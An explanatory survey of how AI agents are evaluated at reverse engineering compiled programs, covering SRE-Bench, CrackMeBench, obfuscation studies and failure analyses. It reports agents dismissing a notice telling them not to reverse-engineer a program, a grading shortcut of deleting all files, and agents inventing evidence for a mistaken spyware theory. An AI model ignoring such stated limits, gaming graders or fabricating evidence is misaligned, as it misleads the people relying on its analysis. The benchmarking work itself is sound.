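Some researchers instead check the logs for signs of recall, flagging runs that submit an answer after little analysis. This catches only the most obvious cases, and it can also flag runs that didn't rely on recall. For example, only 6% of the successful picoCTF runs used a disassembler or decompiler, but most of those puzzles come with source code, so there was little reason to use one.

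Writing the programs privately gives the best protection against recognition but takes the most work. SRE-Bench took 5,000 expert hours, or more than 260 for each of its 19 programs, including work on the graders and protections. Because later models may train on the SRE-Bench paper, its makers replaced the names of important algorithms with those of similar ones. They also checked that a weaker model could recover from the binaries everything the paper discloses.

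Secrecy makes the results harder to verify, because outside researchers can ask the team to test a model but can't inspect the programs. Some authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the paper tests. They bring useful expertise, and nothing suggests that they leaked anything, but readers have to trust them. When an agent uses a model on a company's servers, it sends that company pieces of the disassembly, so even a private test depends on the company keeping them out of its training data. Asjad, by contrast, published the 20 new functions with the paper, so anyone can check the work, but the functions are no longer safe to use as unseen code for later models.

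### When recognition is a skill

Human experts recognise things constantly, though all these remedies treat recognition as a problem. An analyst who sees the AES table would waste time working out each step from the instructions. Benkraouda and colleagues track an agent's progress through eight stages drawn from studies of human analysts. One stage is recognising the main algorithm, which agents reached in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones on NYU-CTF.

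Prior knowledge was also the reason for trying language models. Pearce and colleagues thought Codex might help because it had been exposed to a wide variety of open-source code. The human experts in CREBench could look up any cipher or public library, and they found identification hardest partly because little public information exists on some of the algorithms. It would be odd to let people search for this information but object when a model recalls it.

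Whether a model's prior knowledge counts as skill or leakage depends on how widely it applies. Knowing AES is a skill because it helps with thousands of programs, including ones not yet written, while remembering the flag of one puzzle is leakage because it helps only with that puzzle. Knowledge of gzip falls in between. It is useless on an unrelated format, but programmers often build public libraries into private products, and an analyst who recognises one can skip a lot of code.

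Whether it matters that the model recognised the program also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants an old game running again has no reason to care whether the model read a fan's notes on it. But a company that wants to know whether the model could handle its unpublished payroll tool can learn very little from a success that depended on those notes.

Models often settle too quickly on a familiar but wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly identified ciphers as AES 306 times and GPT-5.2 did so 181 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly identified ciphers as Twofish 150 times. The models frequently mistook ARIA and Square for AES, which both ciphers resemble. A careful analyst would test this guess by encrypting a known message with real AES and comparing the result with the program's output. A mismatch would reveal a difference, perhaps in the cipher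 or only in how the program uses it.

Test designers can reward this kind of checking without banning recognition. In SRE-Bench's dungeon game, the agent has to find six hidden behaviours, and some irrelevant parts of the program contain the same constants as the code it is looking for. An agent that searches for a suspicious constant and stops at the first match may pick the wrong code.

A changed detail can also show whether a model read the code it was given. If the shop's new program starts the discount above twelve items and the agent reports ten, the agent is probably reciting the old source. If it reports twelve, it must have got that number from the new program, even if it remembered the rest. The modified gzip is such a test if the changed lines affect the compressed files. Both models wrote decompressors that restored those files exactly, so in that case they can't have relied on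 memory alone.

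## How well do models do on programs that were never published?

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 puzzles that David and Gervais generated for CrackMeBench in May 2026, but it fully solved only 10 of the 262 test items in SRE-Bench. Neither set of programs was public, so memorization doesn't explain the difference. The programs in SRE-Bench are hundreds of times longer, and a model has to get all six parts of an item right to fully solve it.

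### Small puzzles

A crackme is a small program written as an exercise for reverse engineers. It asks for a password, a serial number or a file, and the agent has to work out what the program will accept. One of the generated programs contains only a scrambled copy of its password. Suppose it scrambles each character by XORing its code with the hexadecimal number 5A, which flips the bits that are set in 5A, and then rotating the eight bits left by three places (the constants here are made up). The letter k has the code 6B. XOR turns it into 31 and the rotation turns that into 89, so the file contains 89. An agent that has read these steps in the machine code can write a script of a few lines that undoes them in reverse order to recover the whole password, then run the program to confirm it.

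Six of the 12 tasks are harder. For example, their programs may scatter the checks among misleading branches or decrypt them only while running. Some tasks at both levels require a script that turns any username into a valid serial number. The grader tries the script on usernames the agent has never seen, so copying one working example doesn't help.

Each run lasted at most five minutes. On the easier half, GPT-5.5 solved all six tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved five and Kimi K2 solved four. On the harder half, GPT-5.5 solved five, Claude Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. No model solved the serial number task written in Rust.

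All 13 failed runs ended without a submission, and every answer the agents submitted was right the first time. The models therefore ran out of time rather than misreading the code, and because the time limit was so short, the score partly measures speed. On the task with misleading branches, Claude ran only eight commands in five minutes, while GPT-5.5 ran twelve and finished in a little over two minutes. David and Gervais also saw agents find the check and then keep exploring instead of submitting an answer.

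Puzzles like these soon saturate, meaning the best models solve nearly all of them and the scores no longer show which model is better. GPT-5.5 solved all but one task, so a better model could solve only one more. The programs are so short that an agent can read all the relevant code without having to decide what to skip. For most of them, it can also test its answer by running the program.

*Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares agents with human reverse engineers, found a similar ceiling. On two compact challenges, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within a point of the top human result or above it, though six other agents were much less consistent. The strong agents kept fetching new parts of the binary and seldom went back to code they had already inspected, which is a good strategy when the whole program fits in the model's context. A test can also be too hard to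 be useful. Benkraouda and colleagues point out that every model's success rate falls towards zero on some binaries.

### How SRE-Bench works

Spence and colleagues chose five kinds of program: a network protocol, a dungeon game, a file compressor, a piece of simulated malware, and firmware. They wrote the firmware in C, C++ and Rust, and each of the others in those three languages and Go. That makes 19 programs, with an average of about 16,900 lines. They compiled each firmware program in two ways and each of the other 16 programs in 16 ways, half of them with added protection. Each compiled version is an instance, and each instance comes with six tasks:

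```
16 × 16 + 3 × 2 = 262 instances
262 × 6         = 1,572 tasks
```

In the malware task, for example, an agent gets a Linux program that looks like an ordinary utility, with no documentation. When started with an activation key in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), the program imitates six common kinds of malware. It disguises its process, arranges to be restarted, leaves traces of cryptocurrency mining, scrambles files as ransomware does, contacts a control server and pretends to spread to other machines. None of this does real harm. The agent has to write a tool that cleans up afterwards.

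To grade the agent's tool, a script sets up a sandbox with harmless files, some of which closely resemble the malware's. It records their state, starts the malware, runs the tool and checks what is left. The tool earns a point for each kind of malware if it removes the traces, keeps the harmless data and stops the behaviour from coming back. If it damages anything that was there before the infection, it gets zero for the whole instance.

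The malware derives its file names, locations and keys from a secret that changes with every run. If it creates a file called `a91f` on the first run and `07c3` on the next, a tool that deletes `a91f` will fail the second time. The agent has to find the rule that produces the names and build it into its tool.

All the graders are ordinary programs with fixed rules, so no language model judges the answers. The agents can't see the graders and get no feedback on their scores. For every program, the developers wrote a solution that earns all six points, which proves that the tasks are possible. But the developers had the private specifications, so their solutions don't show how well an outside analyst would do.

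During development, Spence and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra on unfinished versions of the tasks to look for ways to earn points without reverse engineering. In the malware task, one shortcut was to delete everything, which the rule about harmless data now prevents. These runs could reveal only the shortcuts that the two models tried. A later model could find others, so anyone interpreting a high score from it would need to check its logs.

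### Scores for the released models

Spence and colleagues first tested models as customers get them, with safeguards that make them refuse work that might help an attacker. Every model ran in the same simple harness at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 steps and six hours per instance. The share of all 262 instances in the table is calculated from Spence and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Graded instances | Fully solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 | Average cost |
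|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.60 |

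DAPLab's project page still lists 31.5% as the best result, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored far higher, at about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per instance.

A run counts as "fully solved" only if the model gets all six tasks right. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 31.5% of its graded runs, although it completed 61.4% of the individual tasks. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs the whole job done, such as a company cleaning an infected machine. For someone who wants to open one simple archive, a decompressor that handles four of the six test archives may be enough.

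Some runs produced nothing to grade, either because the model refused or because the text outgrew its context. Most of the context failures were Grok 4.5's. GPT-6 Astra has the most missing results, 81, and Spence and colleagues put this down to frequent refusals on security grounds. Its success rate depends heavily on whether they count:

```
149 / 181 = 82.3%   of the instances with a graded result
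149 / 262 = 56.9%   of all instances
```

Someone deciding whether to buy access to GPT-6 Astra for this work should look at 56.9%, because a refusal leaves the binary unanalysed. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of shouldn't treat a refusal as a failed attempt. The 82.3% is the better guide for that purpose if the missing instances are about as hard as the rest, but they probably aren't. GPT-6 Astra has no graded result for any of the 64 game instances or the six firmware instances, which together account for 70 of the 81 gaps. Its 82.3% therefore covers only protocols, compressors and malware. Games were its weakest domain when it ran without safeguards, so leaving them out probably raised the score. (It is odd that the model would help with most of the malware but not with a dungeon game.)

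The counts give only a range for GPT-6 Astra's solve rate unless we assume something about the 81 missing instances. It would have solved 149 of 262 (56.9%) if it had failed all 81, and 230 (87.8%) if it had solved them all.

Vals AI counts missing results as zero on its results page, so its figures can differ from those of Spence and colleagues even for the same runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was graded on five of the six firmware instances and got a perfect score on each. Spence and colleagues report its average firmware score as 6.00 out of 6, while Vals AI reports 5.00.

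Refusals also depend on company policy, which can change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Opus 5 still produced a gradable result on 256 instances, perhaps because SRE-Bench doesn't ask for vulnerabilities. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said it planned to allow malware analysis, among other uses, within weeks through a programme with looser safeguards. If the programme reduced refusals, the 56.9% would rise without any improvement in the model's skill.

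### Scores without safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluated five of their own models with the safeguards off and no budget limit. OpenAI ran its models in Codex, and Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code. Including runs at lower reasoning settings, the evaluation took 16,768 attempts and would have cost about $566,000 at public prices. The table shows the results at the highest reasoning setting, where each model had four attempts at every instance. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that fully solved the instance, and pass@4 is the share of instances fully solved in at least one of the four attempts.

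| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

These scores are much higher than in the public test. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 31.5% to 55.8%. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It scored 53.9%, compared with 26.9% for Fable. A low score in the public test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

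The reason for the gap is less clear, since the safeguards, the harness and the limits all changed at once. The limits on steps and time probably explain little of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, because its average public run used 196 of its 500 steps and an hour and a half of its six hours.

The change in conditions raised GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 by roughly twelve points on comparable programs. It scored 82.3% in the public test, where all its graded results came from protocols, compressors and malware. On those categories alone, its unrestricted pass@1 works out at about 94%. Its overall unrestricted score was lower, at 88.0%, but that figure also includes other kinds of programs.

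OpenAI's announcement mixes results from the two kinds of test. Its table of cybersecurity results lists 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the unrestricted runs, but 12.5% is what Opus 5 scored in the public test (32 of 256 graded instances). Opus 5 might have done much better without restrictions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. GPT-6 Astra would very likely still be ahead, since it led by a wide margin in the public test too.

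The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 also needs care, because the 82.1% for Opus 5.5 comes from a prompt with an added sentence explaining how the graders judge the malware cleanup. With the original prompt, it scored 76.3% on pass@1 and 96.6% on pass@4. Malware makes up 64 of the 262 instances, so if the whole gain came from there, the added sentence raised the success rate on malware by about 24 points. Many of the earlier failures would then have come from misreading the assignment, regardless of how well the model had analyzed the binary.

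OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so GPT-6 Astra is no longer the company's newest model. GPT-6 Astra solved all but two SRE-Bench instances at least once, which leaves little room to measure further progress by pass@4. Its pass@1 score could still rise by twelve points.

### Four attempts and one answer

The difference between 88.0% and 99.2% comes from the instances that GPT-6 Astra solved on some attempts and failed on others. Spence and colleagues give the counts:

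| Successful attempts out of four | Instances |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

For pass@1, add up the successful attempts and divide by all 1,048 attempts. For pass@4, count the instances with at least one success:

```
pass@1 = (191×4 + 33×3 + 23×2 + 13×1) / (262×4) = 922 / 1,048 = 88.0%
pass@4 = (191 + 33 + 23 + 13) / 262             = 260 / 262   = 99.2%
```

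The same counts also give the figures for two or three attempts. If c of the four attempts succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked from the four include at least one success is

```
1 − C(4−c, k) / C(4, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. For an instance with two successes, there are six ways to pick two attempts, and only one of them contains both failures, so the chance is 5/6. Averaging over all 262 instances gives 95.3% for two attempts and 98.0% for three. Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt.

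As in matching decompilation, repeated attempts only help if there is a way to recognise a correct one. In SRE-Bench the private grader does that after the runs have finished, but an analyst with a real binary has no such grader. On 69 of the 262 instances, some of the four attempts gave the right answer and others didn't. An analyst who picked one of the four answers at random would be right 88.0% of the time, the same as with a single attempt, so the money spent on the other three would be wasted.

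Comparing the answers could help, since working decompressors should all produce the same files. An analyst could run all four and choose the most common output. Suppose the analyst could do this for every instance and broke ties at random. Voting would always pick the right answer on the 224 instances with three or four successes. On the others, the outcome would depend on whether the wrong answers agreed with each other. Across all 262 instances, the success rate would be between 89.9%, if the wrong answers always agreed, and 95.5%, if they never did. This is better than picking an answer at random, but it can't reach 99.2%. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, and two correct solutions to the dungeon game may use different moves.

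Sometimes an analyst can check the answer directly. The agent working on the compressor has the program that makes the archives, so it can compress files and see whether its decompressor restores them. This doesn't test whether the decompressor can repair the damage in some of the archives it has to open. The malware is harder to check, because a machine may look clean until a hidden trigger that the cleanup tool missed goes off. The game gives no sign when a player sets off one of its six hidden behaviours, so the agent would have to watch the game's memory to detect it.

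Spence and colleagues treat choosing between answers as an open problem. They suggest a test in which the agent must choose one of its four submissions before any of them is graded. An analyst would learn more from a score on that test than from pass@4.

The pass@3 score in CrackMeBench measures whether any of up to three submissions within a single run is right. It equals pass@1 for all three models because no run used more than one submission. In most of these puzzles, the program itself accepts or rejects a password, so an analyst could make repeated attempts and know which one worked.

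### Nineteen programs, five designs

The 262 instances in SRE-Bench are far from independent tests. The 19 programs share no source code, but Spence and colleagues describe them as versions of the same designs in different languages, and the dungeon game behaves identically in all four languages. There are only five designs, and each has the same six tasks in every version.

An agent starts each run afresh, so it can't carry over what it learned from the C version of the game to the Rust version, but it meets the same obstacles in both. In the public test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than half of the individual game tasks, but according to Vals AI, it fully solved none of the 64 game instances. A model that is bad at one step of a design can fail to fully solve dozens of instances for the same reason.

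This makes the scores less certain than the number of instances suggests. If GPT-6 Astra's 181 graded results in the public test were independent, the usual formula for the standard error of its 82.3% would give

```
√(0.823 × 0.177 / 181) = 0.028
```

or about three percentage points. But those results come from only three designs. If all the versions of a design succeeded or failed together, the number to divide by would be 3, and the standard error would be 22 points. The truth is somewhere in between, because results do vary within a design. Three designs are enough to show that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.5 at these tasks. They are too few to predict its success rate on some other company's software to within a few points.

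The six tasks within an instance aren't independent either. In the compressor, each archive adds another layer of processing, and a decompressor that opens the last one can open all the others. In the firmware, the agent has to establish communication before it can attempt anything else. The graders do check 1,572 tasks, but the agents faced fewer different problems than that number suggests.

Spence and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small number of programs, but argue that programs made with less effort are much easier tests, as in their comparison of three compressors.

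The other limit is the programs' size, which ranges from about 8,900 lines for the C firmware to 29,300 for the Go version of the protocol. Large commercial systems have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. *Humans vs. Machines* measured whether 4,000 real binaries would fit in a model's context. After decompilation, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too long for a million-token context, depending on the group of binaries. Disassembly takes about twice as much space again.

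Most real binaries in every group would therefore fit, which suggests that the programs in SRE-Bench are not unrealistically small. For binaries that don't fit, an agent would have to rely much more on its notes, including any mistakes in them. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 61 steps per instance in the public test, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle a program fifty times as long.

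## What makes a program hard for a model to understand?

A program's difficulty depends on more than its length. The same source code can compile to a file that most agents can read or to one that stops nearly all of them, depending on the compiler's settings and what the vendor does to the file afterwards. Human analysts know from experience which of these changes slow them down, but the changes may not affect models in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

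### Optimisation, libraries and names

SRE-Bench can separate some of these effects because 16 of its programs each come in eight unprotected versions, one for each combination of optimisation, static linking and stripping. Static linking copies library code into the file, so the program's own functions are mixed in with many library functions.

Spence and colleagues describe optimisation and linking as the main obstacles for a human analyst. Neither made much difference to the four strongest models in the public test, though optimisation lowered weaker models' scores by 17–41%. The researchers didn't time any people on these programs, so their claim about human analysts is based on general experience.

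Stripping had a much bigger effect on the weaker models. The bottom four lost 50–71% of their score, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10–15%. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same with and without names (5.39 and 5.36 out of 6). Spence and colleagues infer that weaker models rely on names to understand the code. In an unstripped shop program, an agent can read the name `order_price` and guess what the function does. Without the name, it has to work out from a comparison and some arithmetic that the function calculates a price, which the weaker models often can't do.

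The inference is reasonable, but names also help an agent find the right function. SRE-Bench's dungeon game keeps its text scrambled until it runs, so an agent can't search for a telltale message, and function names may be its best way to find the relevant code. A weak agent might understand a function once it got there. Pointing agents to the functions that matter, without revealing their names, would show how much of the loss comes from searching. The percentages are also based on small numbers. From the published totals, GPT-5.5 averaged about 1.8 points out of 6 on the unprotected versions, and GLM-5.2 about 0.4.

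The programming language also matters, but its effect varies by model and program. Most models did better on programs written in C than on those in Rust or Go, and GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high on C as on Rust. Spence and colleagues suggest that this is partly because decompilers print C-like code, and because Rust and Go add a lot of their own code to the compiled program. GPT-6 Astra, however, did best on Go and worst on C in the public test. When it ran without safeguards, it fully solved the C version of the dungeon game in 91% of attempts and the Rust version in 36%, although the two games behave identically, but it did better in Rust than in C on the network protocol.

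### Encryption, virtual machines and debugger checks

Developers can protect a program to make it deliberately hard to understand. One common method is to encrypt the code. The shop function's fifteen bytes would appear in the file as fifteen meaningless ones, and the program would decrypt them only when it needed to run them. Another method translates the function into instructions for a virtual machine inside the program, so Ghidra can show the interpreter but not the pricing rule.

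A third kind checks whether a debugger is attached. A simple program might quit when it finds one, which shows the analyst where the check is. SRE-Bench's protections instead use the result of the check to calculate the decryption key. If a debugger is attached, the key is wrong and the program fails later, in garbled code, with no sign of the cause.

Early in 2025, much weaker protection was enough to defeat the leading models. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, tested eight of them on one 15-line C function, which applies one of four formulas depending on the remainder when it divides its input by four. They used three kinds of obfuscation and rated how much help each model needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (start again). One kind, bogus control flow, adds branches that never run. In the shop program it might look like this, where x is any whole number:

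```c
if (x * (x - 1) % 2 == 0)
    return order_price(n);
else
    return junk(n);
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even and the program never runs the junk code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized this trick without help. GPT-4o treated the condition as if it could fail, and its final code had an empty function where the calculation should have been.

When the researchers combined all three kinds, five models made errors too basic to correct and the other three produced nothing useful. Tkachenko and colleagues, who work for the software protection company Promon, called this "a clear upper bound on current capabilities". This was fair for models that had only the assembly text and a chat window. Models have since improved, and agents have gained tools for running code, so later results don't measure progress in the models alone.

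Spence and colleagues measured the effect of SRE-Bench's protections by comparing versions that were all optimised, stripped and statically linked. The effects shown in the table come from a looser comparison between all the protected versions and all the unprotected ones.

| Model | Score out of 6, unprotected | Score out of 6, protected | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
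|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

On the protected versions, GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, at about 1.5 times the cost per point. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost half its score, and Fable lost nearly all of its score. No other model scored above 0.33 on these versions.

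Fable's starting score is probably too high. It averages at most 16 runs, one per program, and excludes any that produced no result. Four of the 16 programs are malware, and Fable averaged only 0.19 on malware across the whole benchmark. If it had averaged 0.19 on those four and scored perfectly on the other twelve, its starting score would have been only about 4.5, so some of the malware runs are probably missing. A fall from 4.5 to 0.32 would still be very large.

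Fable's underlying model can evidently handle protected programs. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, fully solved 54% of its attempts on unprotected programs and about 52% on protected ones. In the public test, Fable earned 35 points in 111 protected runs, which allows for at most five full solves, so something about that test stopped it. The safeguards may well be the cause, since working through encrypted code can look like an attack, but they weren't the only difference between the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on protected programs in both settings, though the drop was smaller without restrictions, where its success rate fell from 64% to about 47%.

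The protections' difficulty for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly followed the order the designers intended. It averaged around 3.1 points on versions that decrypt the whole program at the start, and 1.9 on two of the strictest versions, which keep most of the code encrypted while the program runs. GPT-6 Astra's scores did not follow this order.

The designers also tried a protection aimed only at AI, asking the agent in a notice not to reverse-engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed it in one step. In one version the notice helped an agent find the protected code, so the designers turned it off.

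### How agents get stuck

Scores don't show where an agent went wrong, so Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues examined the logs of three agents in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a study presented at a workshop in February 2026. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.1, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro up to three attempts at each of 24 password-checking puzzles from 2025 security competitions.

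The researchers divide an agent's work into observing, comprehending and planning. In the shop example, the agent observes when it decompiles `FUN_00401130`, comprehends when it concludes that the function gives a bulk discount, and plans when it chooses to test orders of 1 to 30 items. Hidden code and checks for a debugger mostly interfere with observing, while complicated code and false clues mostly interfere with comprehending.

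The researchers found four weaknesses in the failed runs. The published results cover 41 failures, counting runs with and without a decompiler separately. The researchers tagged 26 of them for sticking to a plan that wasn't working, 16 for losing track of earlier evidence as the run got longer, 13 for accepting a tool's output or the agent's own guess without checking it, and 7 for expecting code to resemble what the agent saw in training. Many failures have two tags.

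These labels are more useful as descriptions than as explanations. Two people assigned them after reading the logs, knowing that the runs had failed. An agent that fails has, almost by definition, not switched to a plan that works. To show that persistence causes failures, someone would have to interrupt stuck agents, make them try another approach, and see how many then succeed.

The decompiler experiment is more informative because the researchers ran the same puzzles with and without the tool. Claude Code solved 15 puzzles with a decompiler and 17 without, while Codex solved 14 either way. When the agents had a decompiler, they mainly used it to find their way around the program, but read the assembly for details. One puzzle hides its logic in C++ error handling, and Claude Code solved it only without the decompiler, whose output left out the low-level details that mattered. A difference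 of two puzzles could easily be luck, but the agents clearly didn't depend on the decompiler.

This seems to conflict with Kohli and colleagues' finding that a model recovered working code more often from Ghidra's output than from assembly. But their model translated each function in a single pass, whereas these agents could run the program and test their ideas. The competition puzzles are also small, and many contain tricks that make decompiler output unreliable. A decompiler might help an agent much more on a large ordinary program.

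Benkraouda and colleagues used a larger set of runs to find the stage at which agents fail. On the harder of their two puzzle sets, 54% of both successful and failed runs worked out the relevant branches. The two groups first differed at the next stage, recognising the main algorithm. At the stage after that, 49% of successful runs worked out what conditions a correct input must meet, compared with 19% of failed runs. A language model judged whether runs completed each stage, and it agreed with a human expert 88% of the time on a sample of 15 runs.

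The agents solved few of the puzzles they had failed when given more time and money. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Claude Opus 4.7 solve four of the 28 puzzles it had failed. Prompting a Codex model to keep going let it solve 10–15% of the puzzles it had failed. The models might have solved some of these on a second attempt without any changes, so the real benefit may be even smaller. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they lacked competence rather than resources.

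That may be true of those models on those puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on SRE-Bench at a higher reasoning setting. It fully solved the task in 5.8% of attempts at the medium setting and 55.8% at the highest, while its average output grew from 29,000 to 242,000 tokens. Two extra dollars for a stuck agent may pay only for more rereading, whereas a higher reasoning setting changes how the model works from the start. It's risky to call a program too hard for a model after trying only one setting.

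### Familiar patterns and false clues

In one competition, only 2.1% of teams solved a puzzle that all three agents solved, most of them in under 20 minutes. The program contains a puzzle in which the player connects sections of pipe, but it represents the pieces as messages between processes. The agents also succeeded on programs built around the Japanese logic puzzles Nurikabe and Kakuro, which few teams had solved. Nishizaka and colleagues think agents recognise the underlying game more easily than people do because they have seen so many examples. The human solve rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because teams choose which puzzles to try and some may have used AI.

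The same habit can mislead agents. Another puzzle combines the structure of one published cipher with constants that resemble those of other ciphers. In several runs, the agent settled on the wrong cipher and kept trying to make it fit. In a third puzzle, the decompiler's output appears to show the program calling a function that checks the password, but the program never runs that function. Several agents analysed it and produced a false solution.

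Quarkslab, which sells software protection, gave Claude Code 80 minutes to recover hidden text from protected programs. In one session, the agent looked for code for the SH-2, a Hitachi processor from the 1990s, because a file name contained "sh2", which stood for "string hider, version 2". In other sessions, agents saw the program checking for debuggers and wrongly concluded that it was spyware. They kept this idea for the rest of the analysis, sometimes inventing evidence for it, and sounded as confident as when they were right.

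False clues can mislead people as well as models. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, five models tried to analyse fast16, a piece of malware built for sabotage. At best, they concluded that it was a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, and got no further. Most human analysts had made the same mistake at first, but some later corrected it.

Quarkslab argues that AI hasn't broken obfuscation, because it never saw an agent undo a protection. The agents avoided untangling the code, for example by running small parts of it in an emulator and collecting the results. But when Quarkslab chose its 80-minute limit, the average time to recover text from protected code was about 45 minutes. A leak that fast harms a customer whether or not the agent understood the protection. Quarkslab is more convincing when it says that protection still makes an attack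 take more work, and that a program should respond to tampering with a believable wrong answer, because an agent may accept it and stop.

### Unfamiliar processors

An instruction set that no model has seen should remove many of these familiar patterns. Eight of the 24 competition puzzles come close to this because each contains its own virtual machine. Agents solved six of the eight by writing a disassembler or an emulator for the invented instructions.

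One of the two failures involved WebAssembly, a standard instruction format for web browsers. The puzzle came with a modified version of an open-source interpreter that changes which number stands for which instruction. In standard WebAssembly, the byte 6A means "add two numbers", but here it could mean something else. Human solvers used the interpreter's published source code to find the part that handles the instruction numbers. The agents worked only from the binary and kept assuming the standard meanings, although they could have looked up the source online. The puzzle was hard for people too, and only 3.5% of teams solved it.

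There is less evidence from real chips. When Aznarez and Borgogno tried to recover the instruction set of their vape's processor, they first used language models for every stage. The models were good at working out what instructions meant from the text printed by the manufacturer's disassembler. They were unreliable at finding which bits held which value, even when given the evidence. Ordinary code does this better. It can collect the instructions that use register 5 and those that use register 11, then look for bits that are constant within each group but differ between the two.

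The finished pipeline recovered about 98% of the instructions in a test program for MIPS, a well-documented processor, and did roughly 91% of that work without calling a model. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could decode an unknown processor alone. An agent might write the bit-comparing code itself, but that would need a separate test.

*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested the opposite skill, writing programs for unfamiliar machines. It gave 14 small open models the full rules of five machines from programming games. One machine has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. To add a to b, a program has to subtract a from zero and then subtract the result from b. The best model solved 23 of 92 tasks on the first attempt and 56 within five attempts. On the one-instruction machine,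 89% of first attempts weren't valid programs. These models are far weaker than the top models on SRE-Bench, and they had a manual, so the results are a poor guide to how a leading agent would do without one.

SRE-Bench's firmware tasks use a fictional microcontroller, though its core instruction set is presumably an ordinary one. The agent can learn about the invented parts, which include an encrypted start-up process and custom ciphers, by sending up to 5,000 commands per session to a simulated chip. The firmware also hides important constants in small virtual machines that have invented instruction sets. The last of the six tasks requires the agent to recover some of these constants, so a full score shows that it coped with at least one invented instruction set. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 got full scores on all 24 of their firmware attempts.

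An analyst who had only the raw firmware of an unknown chip would have a much harder task, with no interpreter to read, no disassembler and no device to experiment on. None of these studies gave an agent that task.

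## Does success on one kind of program predict success on another?

In SRE-Bench, the same models worked on five kinds of program. For some of those models, success on one kind barely predicts how often they succeed on another. So a model that rebuilds an old game may not be able to reverse-engineer software in general, though people often conclude that it can.

### What an average of 54% can hide

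The table shows how often each model fully solved an instance in one attempt, without safeguards and at the highest reasoning setting. Each figure combines the results that Spence and colleagues report separately for each programming language.

| Model | Protocol | File format | Game | Malware | Firmware | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 100% | 88.0% |
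| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 96.5% | 91.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 100% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 100% | 53.9% |

Claude Mythos 5.1 averages 53.9% on SRE-Bench, but its score on each kind of program is far from that average. It succeeded in 507 of 512 attempts on protocols and file formats, and in 34 of 512 on games and malware. The average is close to half only because the benchmark has equal numbers of samples from these four kinds. With twice as many game and malware samples, the model would average about 38%.

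Testing only protocols and file formats would put Mythos 5.1 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 99% to 97%, but GPT-6 Astra leads 78% to 7% on games and malware. Extra attempts don't close the gap. With four tries at each instance, Mythos 5.1 solved 16% of the games and 28% of the malware, and it solved none of the 16 Rust versions of the game.

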